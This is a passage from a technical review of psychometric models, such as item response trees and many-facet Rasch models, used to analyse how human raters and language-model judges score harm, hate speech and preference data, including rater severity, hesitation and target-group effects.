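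A tree can include times more directly, as De Boeck and Partchev did when they separated fast from slow answers on intelligence tests. For harm ratings, an analyst could model each rater's times alongside the node 1 decisions, with terms for the rater's usual speed and the reply's length. If raters who often answer "unsure" took longer than usual on the replies where they did so, that would support reading node 1 as hesitation. The nurse who immediately declines every legal question would show the opposite pattern.

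### Times and stated strength in real preference data

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare test with real comparisons of chatbot replies. It uses MultiPref, which records response times and the stated strength of each preference. The method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, without assuming a formula for response times, and trains a reward model to reproduce both the ranking and the choices. When it uses response times, it ranks each rater's answers only against that rater's other answers, within groups of similar text length, so differences in reading speed and text length matter less.

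Response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. Stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points, and with this signal the method matched ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs.

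Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because raters also had to state the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and give reasons, which all added to the recorded time. A form that timed only the choice might work better. The weak result for stated strength may partly reflect the method, which can only rank pairs with different labels and discards ties. Strength also differs from confidence, since a rater can be sure that one reply is only slightly better.

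Agreement between raters is the most useful signal, but it measures how much people differ rather than how much any one of them hesitates. It also requires several ratings per pair, whereas response times and stated preference strength are available from a single rater.

In simulations where times did depend on preference strength, Kaufmann and colleagues' method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training. The method had to separate raters by speed. With times from a drift-diffusion model and simulated differences in rater speed, accuracy was 77.7% when the method ranked times within groups of similar speed, 76.3% when it ignored times, and 69.9% when it ranked all times together. Sawarni and colleagues' gains on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images also come from simulated choices and times. The best results for using times in preference learning thus mostly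 assume that times depend on preference strength, a relationship that MultiPref did not show.

### The cost of asking

Asking raters directly about their uncertainty requires new data and more effort. Guerdan and colleagues expect response sets to increase raters' mental load and therefore the cost of each rating, and Sawarni and colleagues make the same point about confidence scores. An extra question may also change the answer, because a rater who has to consider whether "no" is reasonable may start to doubt a quick "yes".

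Raters' reports of uncertainty also depend on how well they can judge it. The fingerprint examiners' difficulty ratings suggest that people have some insight into their uncertainty, but raters will probably differ in how readily they mark two answers, as examiners did in how readily they reported difficulty. An analyst would have to model this tendency too, with a person parameter like the one at node 1.

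A tree model needs no extra data from raters if the form already had an "unsure" or "tie" option, and it can be fitted to old ratings even when the raters are no longer available. However, its estimates depend on which tree the analyst chose. If raters were forced to choose between two answers, the data contain no outcome for the tree's first node.

A safety team could check a tree fitted to a large existing dataset by collecting a small amount of direct data. It might ask the same raters to mark every reasonable answer on 200 replies they had not yet seen, then compare their answers with the tree's predictions for them. Some raters should mark both answers more often than others do on the same replies. If those raters also have the lowest estimated readiness to commit, the first node is measuring something that people also report about themselves.

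## Hate speech ratings placed on one shared scale

A tree model separates how hard an output is to judge from how harmful it seems. The main rival approach gives each output a single value and accounts for differences between people with a correction for each rater. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, used this approach to measure how hateful a comment is on a continuous scale, instead of sorting comments into "hateful" and "not hateful".

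### One trait and a correction for each rater

Moderators must compare comments that different people rated. Treating hate speech as one trait makes this possible by giving each comment a single score. The score also allows several cut-offs, such as a warning at one level and removal at a higher one, which a yes-or-no label does not.

Raters don't have to agree for the shared scale to work. Kennedy and colleagues expect a strict rater and a lenient one to answer differently about the same comment, and require only that each applies their own standard consistently. The method also uses the ratings efficiently, because four people who each answer ten questions supply up to 40 answers about a single quantity, whereas a tree would have to divide those answers between its nodes.

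The many-facet Rasch model adds up the separate effects. For comment n, question i, rater j and answer k,

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τᵢₖ

Here θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the question's difficulty, ρ is the rater's severity and τ is the threshold for moving up to answer k. If one rater answers the same question about two comments, subtracting one logit from the other cancels every term except θ. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on who made it or which question they answered. Kennedy and colleagues chose the Rasch family for this property. They rejected models that give some questions more weight than others, because those models don't have it.

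Suppose Hana and Ivo differ only in severity, which is −0.5 for Hana and 1.5 for Ivo. Both judge whether a comment with a hatefulness of 1 is insulting. The question has a difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −1 and 1:

| | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Ivo | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

At each step, Hana's odds of giving the higher answer are exp(2), or 7.4, times Ivo's. Judged by raw means, the comment would look twice as insulting if Hana rated it as it would if Ivo did. The model subtracts each rater's severity and estimates the same hatefulness from either rater.

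The correction also determines what "neither" implies about a comment. Hana is most likely to give that answer to a comment with a hatefulness of −0.5, and Ivo to one with a hatefulness of 1.5, so the model counts Ivo's "neither" as evidence of a more hateful comment than Hana's. As with Farah and Goran in the DICES example, the model can't represent one rater as more hesitant than another who is equally severe.

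### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit rated by 11,143 people. Fewer than 1% of online comments are hateful, so they used an earlier model's predictions to oversample comments likely to be hateful or supportive. Each person received 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set. The shared comments are needed to distinguish a severe rater from one who happened to receive mild comments.

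The ten questions range from the comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for the killing of a large group of people. Their estimated difficulties rose in roughly the expected order, from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. Answers to every pair of questions correlated positively, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.93, and the comment scores had a reliability of 0.94, where 1 would mean no measurement error. These results support treating the ten questions as measures of one trait.

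The support is weaker at the ends of the scale. Kennedy and colleagues sorted the reference comments into eight levels in advance, but the average scores barely differed between hostility and dehumanisation, or between violence and genocide. At the other end, they placed counterspeech, which argues against hate, furthest from hate. But their example of a supportive comment scored −2.99, further from hate than their example of counterspeech at −0.82, and a 2022 paper on the corpus also lists supportive comments as further from hate than counterspeech.

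The good fit was also to data that Kennedy and colleagues had already adjusted. They fitted the model four times, removing more low-quality raters and merging more answer categories as they went. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, and that analysts treat a poor fit as information about the questions or the raters. This approach risks mistaking a careful rater who reaches answers by a different process for a bad one and removing them. A mixture of tree models could describe that rater separately.

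### Merging a category or giving it a node

Thresholds should rise along the scale, because it should take a more hateful comment to move someone from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". When a later threshold falls below an earlier one, the thresholds are disordered. Kennedy and colleagues merged categories because the fit statistics suggested that raters could not tell them apart consistently. They considered this reasonable, since "agree" and "strongly agree" are vague. The scheme that Sachdeva and Boudol used left these categories:

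| Questions | Answers offered | Answers after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, respect | 5 | 5 |
| Insult, attacking or defending | 5 | 4 |
| Humiliation | 5 | 3 |
| Status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide | 5 | 2 |
| Hate speech (yes, no, unclear) | 3 | 2 |

If each question scores from 0 upwards, merging answer categories cuts the highest possible total from 38 to 21. The lost categories include those closest to expressing doubt. Kennedy and colleagues had offered graded answers partly because a yes-or-no label gives raters no way to indicate uncertainty, but on the gravest questions, merging left only two categories. It also removed "unclear", the only explicit option for doubt on the form.

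Suppose that 100 people judge whether a comment calls for violence, and 60 disagree, 10 choose "neither" and 30 agree. An analyst can handle the ten in three ways:

| Treatment of "neither" | Share who see a call for violence | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with "disagree" | 30 of 100 | −0.85 |
| Merge with "agree" | 40 of 100 | −0.41 |
| Separate node | 30 of 90 | −0.69 |

Either merger counts the ten people as having taken a side. A separate node leaves them out of the estimate of violence and records that 90% of people took a side. Merging is better when the categories differ only in emphasis, as "agree" and "strongly agree" may, and a node is better when people choose the category for a different reason. We can't tell which is true from disordered thresholds, because they can appear whenever an answer is rare, as the Rasch analysis of the DICES safety ratings showed.

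Most comments in the corpus have too few ratings for a tree model. With four ratings and a 10% rate of "neither", the standard error of a comment's value at the first node would be about 1.7 logits. But 70 of the reference comments have more than 200 ratings each, and at the same rate their standard errors would be less than 0.24. Those comments could show whether "neither" is most common for moderately hateful comments, as a single shared trait implies, or follows a different pattern.

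### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same ten questions to nine language models. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity. All nine had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning they flagged content more readily. GPT-5.4's severity was −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B's was −0.76, so at each step up the scale, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the answer indicating more hate were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, severity tended to rise with capability, with a correlation of 0.52.

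The gap between model and human ratings depended on the question, so subtracting a single severity value for each model would not make its ratings comparable with people's. Every model was especially ready to answer "yes" to the general hate speech question, while most were more reluctant than expected to see dehumanisation, violence or genocide. In one comment describing violent acts against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models saw a call for violence, but 75% of the humans also saw a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the models (one in nine). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally than people do and apply the general label more broadly.

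The order of the questions also affected severity. When the form began with genocide and ended with sentiment, most models became more severe, and the change was statistically clear for four of them. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84. Severity therefore depends partly on the form, so a correction estimated on one form may not suit another.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a separate scale from the models' answers. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. But the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no consistent order, even though the models agreed well on some of these questions. On violence, for example, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

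Models can agree closely even when the thresholds are disordered. If every model answers "strongly disagree" about mild comments and "strongly agree" about open threats, the models agree almost perfectly and hardly ever use the three answers in between. The five-point scale then works like a yes-or-no question. High agreement therefore shows that the models rank comments alike without showing that the five answers mark successive levels of one trait.

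Two details limit this comparison. Alpha was only 0.547 for genocide, below the 0.640 for humans, so agreement was not high on all the most serious questions. Sachdeva and Boudol also calculated alpha on the 70 reference comments but the thresholds on a larger set of 5,990, which may have contained a different mix of mild and extreme cases.

The most direct challenge to a shared scale is that a model's severity varied with the group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of the nine models and 14 target groups, to adjust the model's severity for comments targeting that group. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 even at a lenient cut-off of p < 0.1. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less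 readily. Using a single severity per model would therefore overcorrect the scores for some groups and undercorrect them for others.

These terms measure departures from human ratings, so they don't show that the models, rather than the human raters, are biased. If human raters were less likely to flag hatred of Muslims than hatred of other groups, a model that treated every group alike would show the same pattern. Readers can also infer little about the size of the effects from the count of 82, because thousands of answers can make a small difference statistically significant.

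### Raters judging comments about their own group

An earlier study of the corpus had already found that human severity depends on the target. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked at 4,276 people who had rated both comments about Black people and comments about white people. They estimated two severities for each person and subtracted one from the other:

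lean = severity on comments about white people − severity on comments about Black people

A positive lean means the person flags comments about Black people more readily than comments about white people. The median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. For equally hateful comments, the typical Black rater's odds of giving a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the typical white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not detectably by income or education.

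A second analysis covered eight racial groups and 55,603 ratings. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters flagged comments about their own group more readily than the rest of the model predicted. The analysis found no clear effect for Latinx raters, although it included many of them.

Leans varied widely among both Black and white raters, so the group medians are a poor guide to individuals. For most people, the target made no statistically detectable difference, partly because each person rated few relevant comments. The 27,019 ratings of comments about the two groups come to about six per person at most.

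Estimating a single severity for each rater cannot remove an effect of this kind. If mostly white raters judge a comment about Black people, any reluctance they share to flag such comments still affects the comment's score after each rater's overall severity is subtracted. An analyst can add a term for the combination of rater group and target, as Sachdeva and colleagues did, but must then decide which group's standard defines the score. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the differences bias, because there is no agreed truth to compare the ratings with, and recommend interventions to bring majority-group raters closer to the sensitivity of the targeted group. That recommendation is a judgement about whose view should count, which cannot be derived from the model.

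This problem is separate from hesitation, since a rater can readily flag hatred of their own group and be sure of every answer. A tree model would have the same problem at its second node if it used one value for each rater's readiness to flag content, regardless of the target.

### Separate thresholds for every rater

Other ordered models keep one trait but let each rater use the scale differently. In *VetScore*, veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners rated 4,068 claims from AI answers. They scored from 1 to 5 how much harm could follow if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people scored each claim, and each rater had their own thresholds:

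log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θₙ − τⱼₖ

Agreement between raters was modest, with an alpha of 0.467. Thresholds differed substantially between raters, but with one exception each rater's thresholds were in the right order. The researchers conclude that the raters used the scale in systematically different ways and were not scoring inconsistently. Ordered thresholds support the claim of systematic differences, but ruling out inconsistency requires repeated ratings, because a person whose scores changed from day to day could still have well-ordered thresholds.

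To combine the scores, they averaged the raters' thresholds and calculated the score a rater with those average thresholds would be expected to give each claim. This average rater gives a 4 or 5 half the time when the expected score reaches 3.43, so they used 3.43 instead of 4 as the human cut-off for high-risk claims. This correction makes sense for a safety team that wants comparable harm scores. But the human raters mostly used scores of 2 to 4, and separate thresholds can't show whether a 3 meant moderate harm or doubt.

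Thresholds can't be out of order in the graded response model, which Choi and colleagues used to test seven language-model judges. The probability of a score is the chance of reaching it minus the chance of reaching the next one, so the thresholds must rise for every probability to be positive. A rarely used score therefore appears as a narrow gap between thresholds, and ordered thresholds are not evidence that raters can tell the scores apart.

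Choi and colleagues also had each judge score the same material under prompts with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Like asking a person the same question twice, this can reveal judges whose scores are unstable. However, they summarise the results as one consistency figure per judge and prompt, which does not show which outputs received inconsistent scores.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the graded response model to combine several judges' scores without human labels. Each judge has its own thresholds and a reliability, α, which measures how sharply its scores respond to quality. A judge's influence is roughly proportional to α², so, other things being equal, a judge with an α of 0.5 has one sixteenth the influence of one with an α of 2. On three benchmarks, the combined scores correlated better with human ratings than simple averages did.

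A judge may have a low α because it answers at random, is undecided about most outputs, or applies a firm standard that the other judges do not share. Ahn's method reduces the judge's influence in every case, which is reasonable when the judges are approximating one agreed quality. But in hate speech ratings, it could discount a minority of raters who see something the majority misses.

### Variation that the ordered model leaves over

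Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for difficult judgements using the variation in scores that the many-facet Rasch model fails to explain. They fitted the model separately to human ratings and to ratings from 17 language-model judges, for 1,600 news summaries rated on four qualities. For each summary and quality, they averaged the absolute differences between the actual scores and the model's expected scores. They call this average "residual hardness".

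Humans and language models ranked the summaries somewhat alike, with a correlation of 0.371, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.089. With only expert raters and the larger language models, the correlation for rankings rose to 0.688, while the one for residual hardness stayed low at 0.092. The language models' scores were hard to predict mainly for factual consistency with the source article, and the humans' scores mainly for coherence. A developer who checked only whether the two groups agreed on quality would miss this difference.

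Cong and colleagues warn against interpreting residual hardness as uncertainty. Disagreement between raters raises the measure, and hesitation they share can lower it. Suppose the model predicts a score of 3 for each of two raters. If they give 1 and 5, the residual hardness is 2, even if both are certain. If both give 3 because they cannot decide, it is 0.

Kennedy and colleagues' corpus records only the answer each rater chose, so it leaves out what raters thought of the other options. They noticed this gap and asked in a footnote whether raters could give a probability for every option. Those probabilities would distinguish a rater torn between 1 and 5 from one who had settled on 3.

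## Questionnaire studies in which people did not decide in the same way

Tree models allow for more differences between raters than the severity correction in the hate speech models does, but they still assume invariance, meaning that all raters follow the same tree and each node's trait means the same thing for all of them. If this assumption fails, a tree model can make a group of decided raters look undecided.

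### Firm raters who look undecided

Suppose that many people mark 20 chatbot replies as harmful or not harmful, with no "unsure" option. Ten replies politely give dangerous instructions, and the other ten are rude but safe. In each of these three populations, half the raters flag each reply:

| Population | Share who flag each reply | Replies each rater flags, out of 20 | Same answer when asked again |
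|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 50% | Mostly 6 to 14 | 50% |
| Half always flag, half never do | 50% | 20 or 0 | 100% |
| Half flag only danger, half flag only rudeness | 50% | 10 | 100% |

If each person rates only one reply, the three populations produce the same data. They also give each reply the same average rating, however many people rate it.

Researchers can quickly identify raters who always or never flag by collecting several ratings from each person. Such raters always give the same verdict on five replies in a row, while a torn rater does so only about 6% of the time. A tree can represent raters who always or never flag because its trait for readiness to flag can be very high or very low.

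The raters who flag only danger or only rudeness are harder to detect. A Rasch node uses only the totals, and here every rater flags ten replies and each reply is flagged by half the raters. The model therefore gives all raters the same trait value and all replies the same item value, and predicts a probability of 0.5 everywhere, just as it does for the torn raters. Only the pattern of answers differs, because one person's verdicts on two dangerous replies always match and their verdicts on a dangerous reply and a rude one never match, whereas the model predicts a match half the time in both cases. Separate traits for sensitivity to danger and to rudeness would fix the model, but the analyst would first have to discover that raters distinguish between the two.

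Asking raters to judge the same reply again can show which of them have firm views and which are torn, as in the repeat tests of preference comparisons, provided they don't remember their first answer. A single reply can be enough for this, but finding out why firm raters disagree requires each rater to judge many different replies.

Researchers have developed several models that account for people deciding in different ways. They tested these models on questionnaires, not AI outputs, so the implications for harm ratings discussed below are inferences.

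### Sorting people by how they answer

A mixture model assumes that a sample contains several unrecorded groups, called latent classes. It estimates separate parameters for each class and each person's probability of belonging to each class. In the 2018 model by Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon, one class follows an ordered model and the other a tree, so each person's middle answers are either all neutral positions or all non-answers.

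The newer model from Tijmstra and Bolsinova allows the same person to give both kinds of middle answer, positions on the scale and non-answers. They fitted it to the answers of 2,000 people to 20 statements about Machiavellianism and estimated that 31% of the middle answers, or 5% of all answers, were non-answers. On an index of fit where lower is better, it scored 103,579, compared with 103,842 for an ordered model and 110,619 for a tree that treated every middle answer as a non-answer. Most middle answers therefore seem to have been positions on the scale. The middle category was labelled "neutral", so the share of non-answers might be higher on a form that says "unsure".

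People differed greatly in their tendency to give non-answers. On the statement most likely to get one, the estimates imply that an average person gives a non-answer about 4% of the time, and someone two standard deviations above average in this tendency does so about half the time. If raters differ as much, "unsure" may be good evidence that a reply is moderately harmful when it comes from one rater, but almost no evidence about harm when it comes from another.

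Alagöz, Meiser and Khorramdel (2025), in *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items*, developed a mixture tree whose classes differ by degree. They criticise earlier trees for assuming that everyone gives the trait and the response style the same weight. On their four-point scale, people first agree or disagree, which depends only on the trait. Whether they then answer strongly also depends on their extreme response style. For someone in class c who agrees,

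logit of "strongly agree" = a꜀θ + e꜀η + d꜀

Here θ is the trait and η is the response style. The weights a and e and the constant d differ between classes, and a and d also differ between questions. For someone who disagrees, the trait term has the opposite sign, because more of the trait makes strong disagreement less likely.

Alagöz and colleagues applied the model to 13,256 people's answers to 20 questions about systematic thinking and chose a solution with two classes. In the larger class, which contained 53% of the people, the average weight was 1.18 for the trait and 0.75 for the style. In the other class, the average weights were 0.73 for the trait and 1.25 for the style.

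If someone is one standard deviation above average on the trait and one below on the style, and agrees with a statement for which d is zero, the probability that they agree strongly is 0.61 in the class where the trait dominates and 0.37 in the class where the style dominates. A single tree with averaged weights would predict about 0.50 for both classes, so the choice would look more evenly balanced than it is in either.

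The classes didn't clearly differ in their overall tendency to give strong answers, so counting those answers would not have revealed them. The number of classes is less certain. Two standard indices favoured three and four classes, but Alagöz and colleagues chose two because that solution was the most stable when they fitted the model to separate parts of the sample. With two classes, 90% of people fell in the same class in both fits, compared with 30% with three classes and 47% with four. The 30% figure for three classes is no better than chance, but it could also arise if the arbitrary class labels were swapped between fits. Even with two classes, the classification accuracy estimated from the model was only about 81%.

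At average age, an estimated 61% of women and 42% of men are in the class where style dominates. If raters differ in the same way, a demographic difference in how often people choose "very harmful" could partly reflect how they use the scale rather than their views about harm.

In simulations, fitting a single tree to a mixed population biased the estimates of response style but barely affected the trait estimates, because all the classes shared the first node. Alagöz and colleagues imposed this restriction so that the trait would mean the same thing in every class. But raters who flag only danger and raters who flag only rudeness differ in the decision that the first node represents. The model could separate them only if the first node also varied between classes, and then the trait might no longer have the same meaning in each class.

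### Finding groups with different node parameters

*Investigating heterogeneity in IRTree models for multiple response processes with score‐based partitioning* (Debelak, Meiser and Gernand, 2024) starts from a recorded characteristic, such as age, rather than inferring unrecorded classes. The method first fits one tree to everyone. Some people's answers pull the estimate of a parameter up and others' pull it down, and at the best estimate these pulls sum to zero. The method then sorts people by the characteristic and adds up their pulls one person at a time. If the parameter is the same for everyone, the running total stays fairly close to zero. If people are sorted from youngest to oldest and the parameter is higher for younger people, the total rises well above zero before returning to it.

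When the test finds a difference, the method tries each possible split that leaves at least 300 people in each group. It fits a separate tree to each group and chooses the split that makes the observed answers most probable.

Debelak and colleagues applied the method to 3,964 employees who had answered six questions about satisfaction with their superiors. The weight of satisfaction in the choice between mild and stronger answers differed with length of service in the same position (p = 0.007). The split was at five years, with weights of 0.777 for shorter service and 0.754 for longer service. For someone whose satisfaction is 2 logits from the average, this difference changes the probability of a stronger answer by no more than about one percentage point.

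A difference in the trait can also look like a difference in the parameters. Each separate tree sets its group's average satisfaction to zero, so if one group is more satisfied, the questions appear easier for that group. When Debelak and colleagues allowed the averages to differ, employees with shorter service were 0.32 logits more satisfied. The weights still differed in the same direction, at 0.810 and 0.737.

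A safety team could use this method to check whether a tree works the same way for raters of different ages, countries or levels of experience. The same caution would apply, because a group that sees more harm in everything could appear to have different item parameters. The method would also fail to detect the split between danger and rudeness unless a recorded characteristic was correlated with it.

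### Strategies that shift during a questionnaire

The way a person decides can also change between the first question and the last. Merhof and Meiser (2023), in *Dynamic Response Strategies*, built a tree in which the weight of each trait or response style depends on a question's position i among I questions:

weight at question i = first weight + (last weight − first weight) × [(i − 1) / (I − 1)]^λ

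The weight changes at a steady rate if λ is 1 and mostly early if λ is below 1. They fitted the model to 1,000 people's answers to 120 personality questions on a five-point scale. From the first question to the last, the weight of the midpoint style rose by 0.31 and that of the extreme style by 0.54.

A rising weight means that people's habits had more influence on whether they chose the middle category, not that everyone chose it more often. The odds of a middle answer rose by a factor of 1.36 for someone one standard deviation above average on the midpoint style, and fell by the same factor for someone one standard deviation below.

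Merhof and Meiser interpret this as fatigue and declining effort. But the estimates of λ imply that about half of the change in the midpoint style and more than 60% of the change in the extreme style had happened by question 30. People might instead have settled into a routine for using the scale.

The evidence that the trait lost influence is weaker. Its weight fell by 0.28 in the choice between agreeing and disagreeing and by 0.12 in the choice of a strong answer. When the model also let weights vary from question to question, the plausible ranges for both changes included zero, while both response styles still gained influence. The fall in the choice between agreeing and disagreeing was probably an effect of wording. Negatively worded questions had a weaker link with the trait early on, and they were more common later in the questionnaire. For positively worded questions alone, the weight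 showed no clear change.

Raters who judge hundreds of replies in a row may change in similar ways, so that a late "unsure" reflects habit more than an early one does. To test this, a safety team would need to show each rater the replies in a different random order. With a fixed order, the team could not tell whether the raters had changed or the later replies were different. This model would also miss differences in stamina between raters, because its weights change in the same way for everyone.

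### A response style that absorbs the trait

The trait estimated at a node may not be the one its name suggests. *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* (Merhof, Böhm and Meiser, 2023) describes a "mimicry effect", in which the estimated response style partly reflects the trait of interest.

The simulated answers, on a four-point agreement scale, came from an ordered model with a single trait and no response style. The tree fitted to these answers was of a common type, in which the trait governs agreement and an extreme response style governs strong answers. Since the simulated people had no such style, its estimated correlation with the trait should have been zero. It was zero when agreement and disagreement were balanced, but 0.74 when people's average trait level was one standard deviation above the questions' average position, and it reached 0.83 in the most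 skewed condition.

A stronger trait makes people who agree more likely to agree strongly, but people who disagree less likely to disagree strongly. An extreme response style makes both strong answers more likely. If most answers are agreements, the trait and the style have nearly the same effect, so one can substitute for the other in the model. If agreements and disagreements are balanced, the trait's opposite effects on the two sides of the scale cancel out.

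More data did not reduce the effect, which was about as large with 2,000 people as with 100 and with 40 questions as with 5. Fixing the correlation at zero only hid part of the problem. Letting the trait influence every node worked, bringing the estimated variance of the nonexistent style close to zero. Meiser and colleagues recommend this design whenever the trait and the style could plausibly both affect a decision.

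Merhof and colleagues also found signs of the effect in 4,411 students' answers to an international school survey. In a model where the trait could influence every node, the correlation between extreme response style and students' ratings of their own reading fell from 0.41 to 0.19. The correlation with enjoyment of reading rose from 0.02 to 0.13, although the answers about enjoyment looked roughly balanced.

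Using the wrong model made the estimates of the trait of interest only slightly less accurate. In the first simulation, they correlated at 0.87 to 0.88 with the true values, compared with about 0.91 for the correct model. Mimicry is therefore a minor problem for researchers who only want to correct for response styles, but a serious one for those who want to measure hesitation, because they need the estimate of the trait at the "unsure" node.

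The same effect could occur in harm ratings. Suppose that three raters follow an ordered model with thresholds at −1 and 1 and differ only in severity:

| Severity | "Unsure" about a mild reply (−2) | Logit of committing on the mild reply | "Unsure" about a harmful reply (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (flags readily) | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 1 (flags reluctantly) | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.47 |

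If most of the replies are mild, a tree would estimate that the rater who flags readily is the least willing to commit. This difference comes entirely from severity, because this rater places mild replies closer to the middle of the harm scale. With equal numbers of mild and harmful replies, the two outer raters would answer "unsure" equally often. Harm ratings are often lopsided, as in DICES-350, where most of the overall labels were "safe". An "unsure" trait estimated from such data may partly measure raters' views about harm.

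Letting the harm trait influence every node may not solve this problem. On the agreement scale, people agree or disagree before they reach the node for strong answers, so the trait can have opposite effects on the two sides. If "unsure" is the first node, raters have not yet chosen a side, so a single trait term there could correct for a set of mostly mild replies but not for a mixed set. The nodes in Merhof and Meiser's 2024 paper, where an outcome is most likely when the person and the item are close together, might work better.

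### Whether midpoint-style estimates are valid

Researchers can also check a response-style trait by testing whether it predicts how the same people answer unrelated questions. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models*, did this with 7,570 students in Germany. They estimated a midpoint style from nine questions about confidence in learning, then compared it with the students' grades and their answers to 60 varied questions. The rival model in the table sums the effects of confidence and the response styles for each category, instead of assigning them to separate nodes.

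| Correlation of the estimated midpoint style with | Tree | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle answers to the 60 questions | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Share of extreme answers to the 60 questions | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Grades | −0.34 | −0.19 |

The tree's midpoint trait predicted how rarely students gave extreme answers about as well as it predicted how often they gave middle ones. It was also much more strongly correlated with grades than the actual share of middle answers was (−0.11), which suggests that it partly measured students' confidence in learning. The choice of tree partly explains the weak result, because the same trait also affected the choice of categories next to the midpoint. Removing that node raised the first correlation to 0.48 but left the correlation with grades at −0.35. Mimicry is a likely explanation, because each node in this tree depended on a single trait.

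Adding questions on another subject improved the estimate of extreme response style. In a second study, of 1,725 students in Shanghai, a tree estimated this style from eight questions about confidence in mathematics. The estimate correlated at 0.51 with mathematics test scores and only 0.37 with extreme answers elsewhere. After Zhang and Wang added five questions about mathematics anxiety, the correlation with test scores fell to 0.40 and the correlation with extreme answers rose to 0.47. The estimate was still imperfect, but it was now more closely related to the style than to mathematical ability.

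A safety team could run a similar check by having the same raters judge something other than harm, such as factual accuracy, with an "unsure" option. If raters' readiness to commit to a verdict on harm predicts how often they answer "unsure" about accuracy, it probably reflects a general habit. If it predicts which harm verdicts they give better than it predicts their "unsure" answers about accuracy, it probably reflects, in part, a view about harm. Differences in expertise could complicate the comparison, since a rater may be confident about one subject and not the other.

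### How much data these models need

The simulations give a rough guide to the amount of data required:

| Model | People simulated | Questions per person | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture tree | 1,000 to 3,000 | 10 to 30 | More than 1,000 people, more than 10 questions and clearly different classes |
| Tree with two meanings for the middle answer | 1,000 to 2,000 | 25 or 50 | Many questions, to estimate the tendency to give non-answers |
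| Partitioned tree | 1,000 or 2,000 | 6 or 10 | At least 300 people in each group |
| Dynamic tree | 500 or 1,000 | 20 or 40 | The larger sizes if the change is small |

Merhof and Meiser found that when strategies changed only slightly, the dynamic tree was chosen as the best model in only 50% of datasets with 500 people and 20 questions, compared with 92% of those with 1,000 people and 40 questions. The mixture tree's performance depended most on how much the classes differed. When the classes were very similar, it assigned only about half the people to the right class, regardless of the amount of data.

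Safety datasets usually contain far fewer people than this. DICES-350 has 104 raters, too few for even one group of 300, but each rated 350 conversations. In the mixture simulations, asking each person more questions improved the sorting of people into classes considerably, while adding people made little difference, so long rating records could partly make up for a shortage of raters. They would help less with estimating the item parameters of each class. In a class of 50 raters, the standard error for a conversation that 10% of them flag would be about 0.47 logits.
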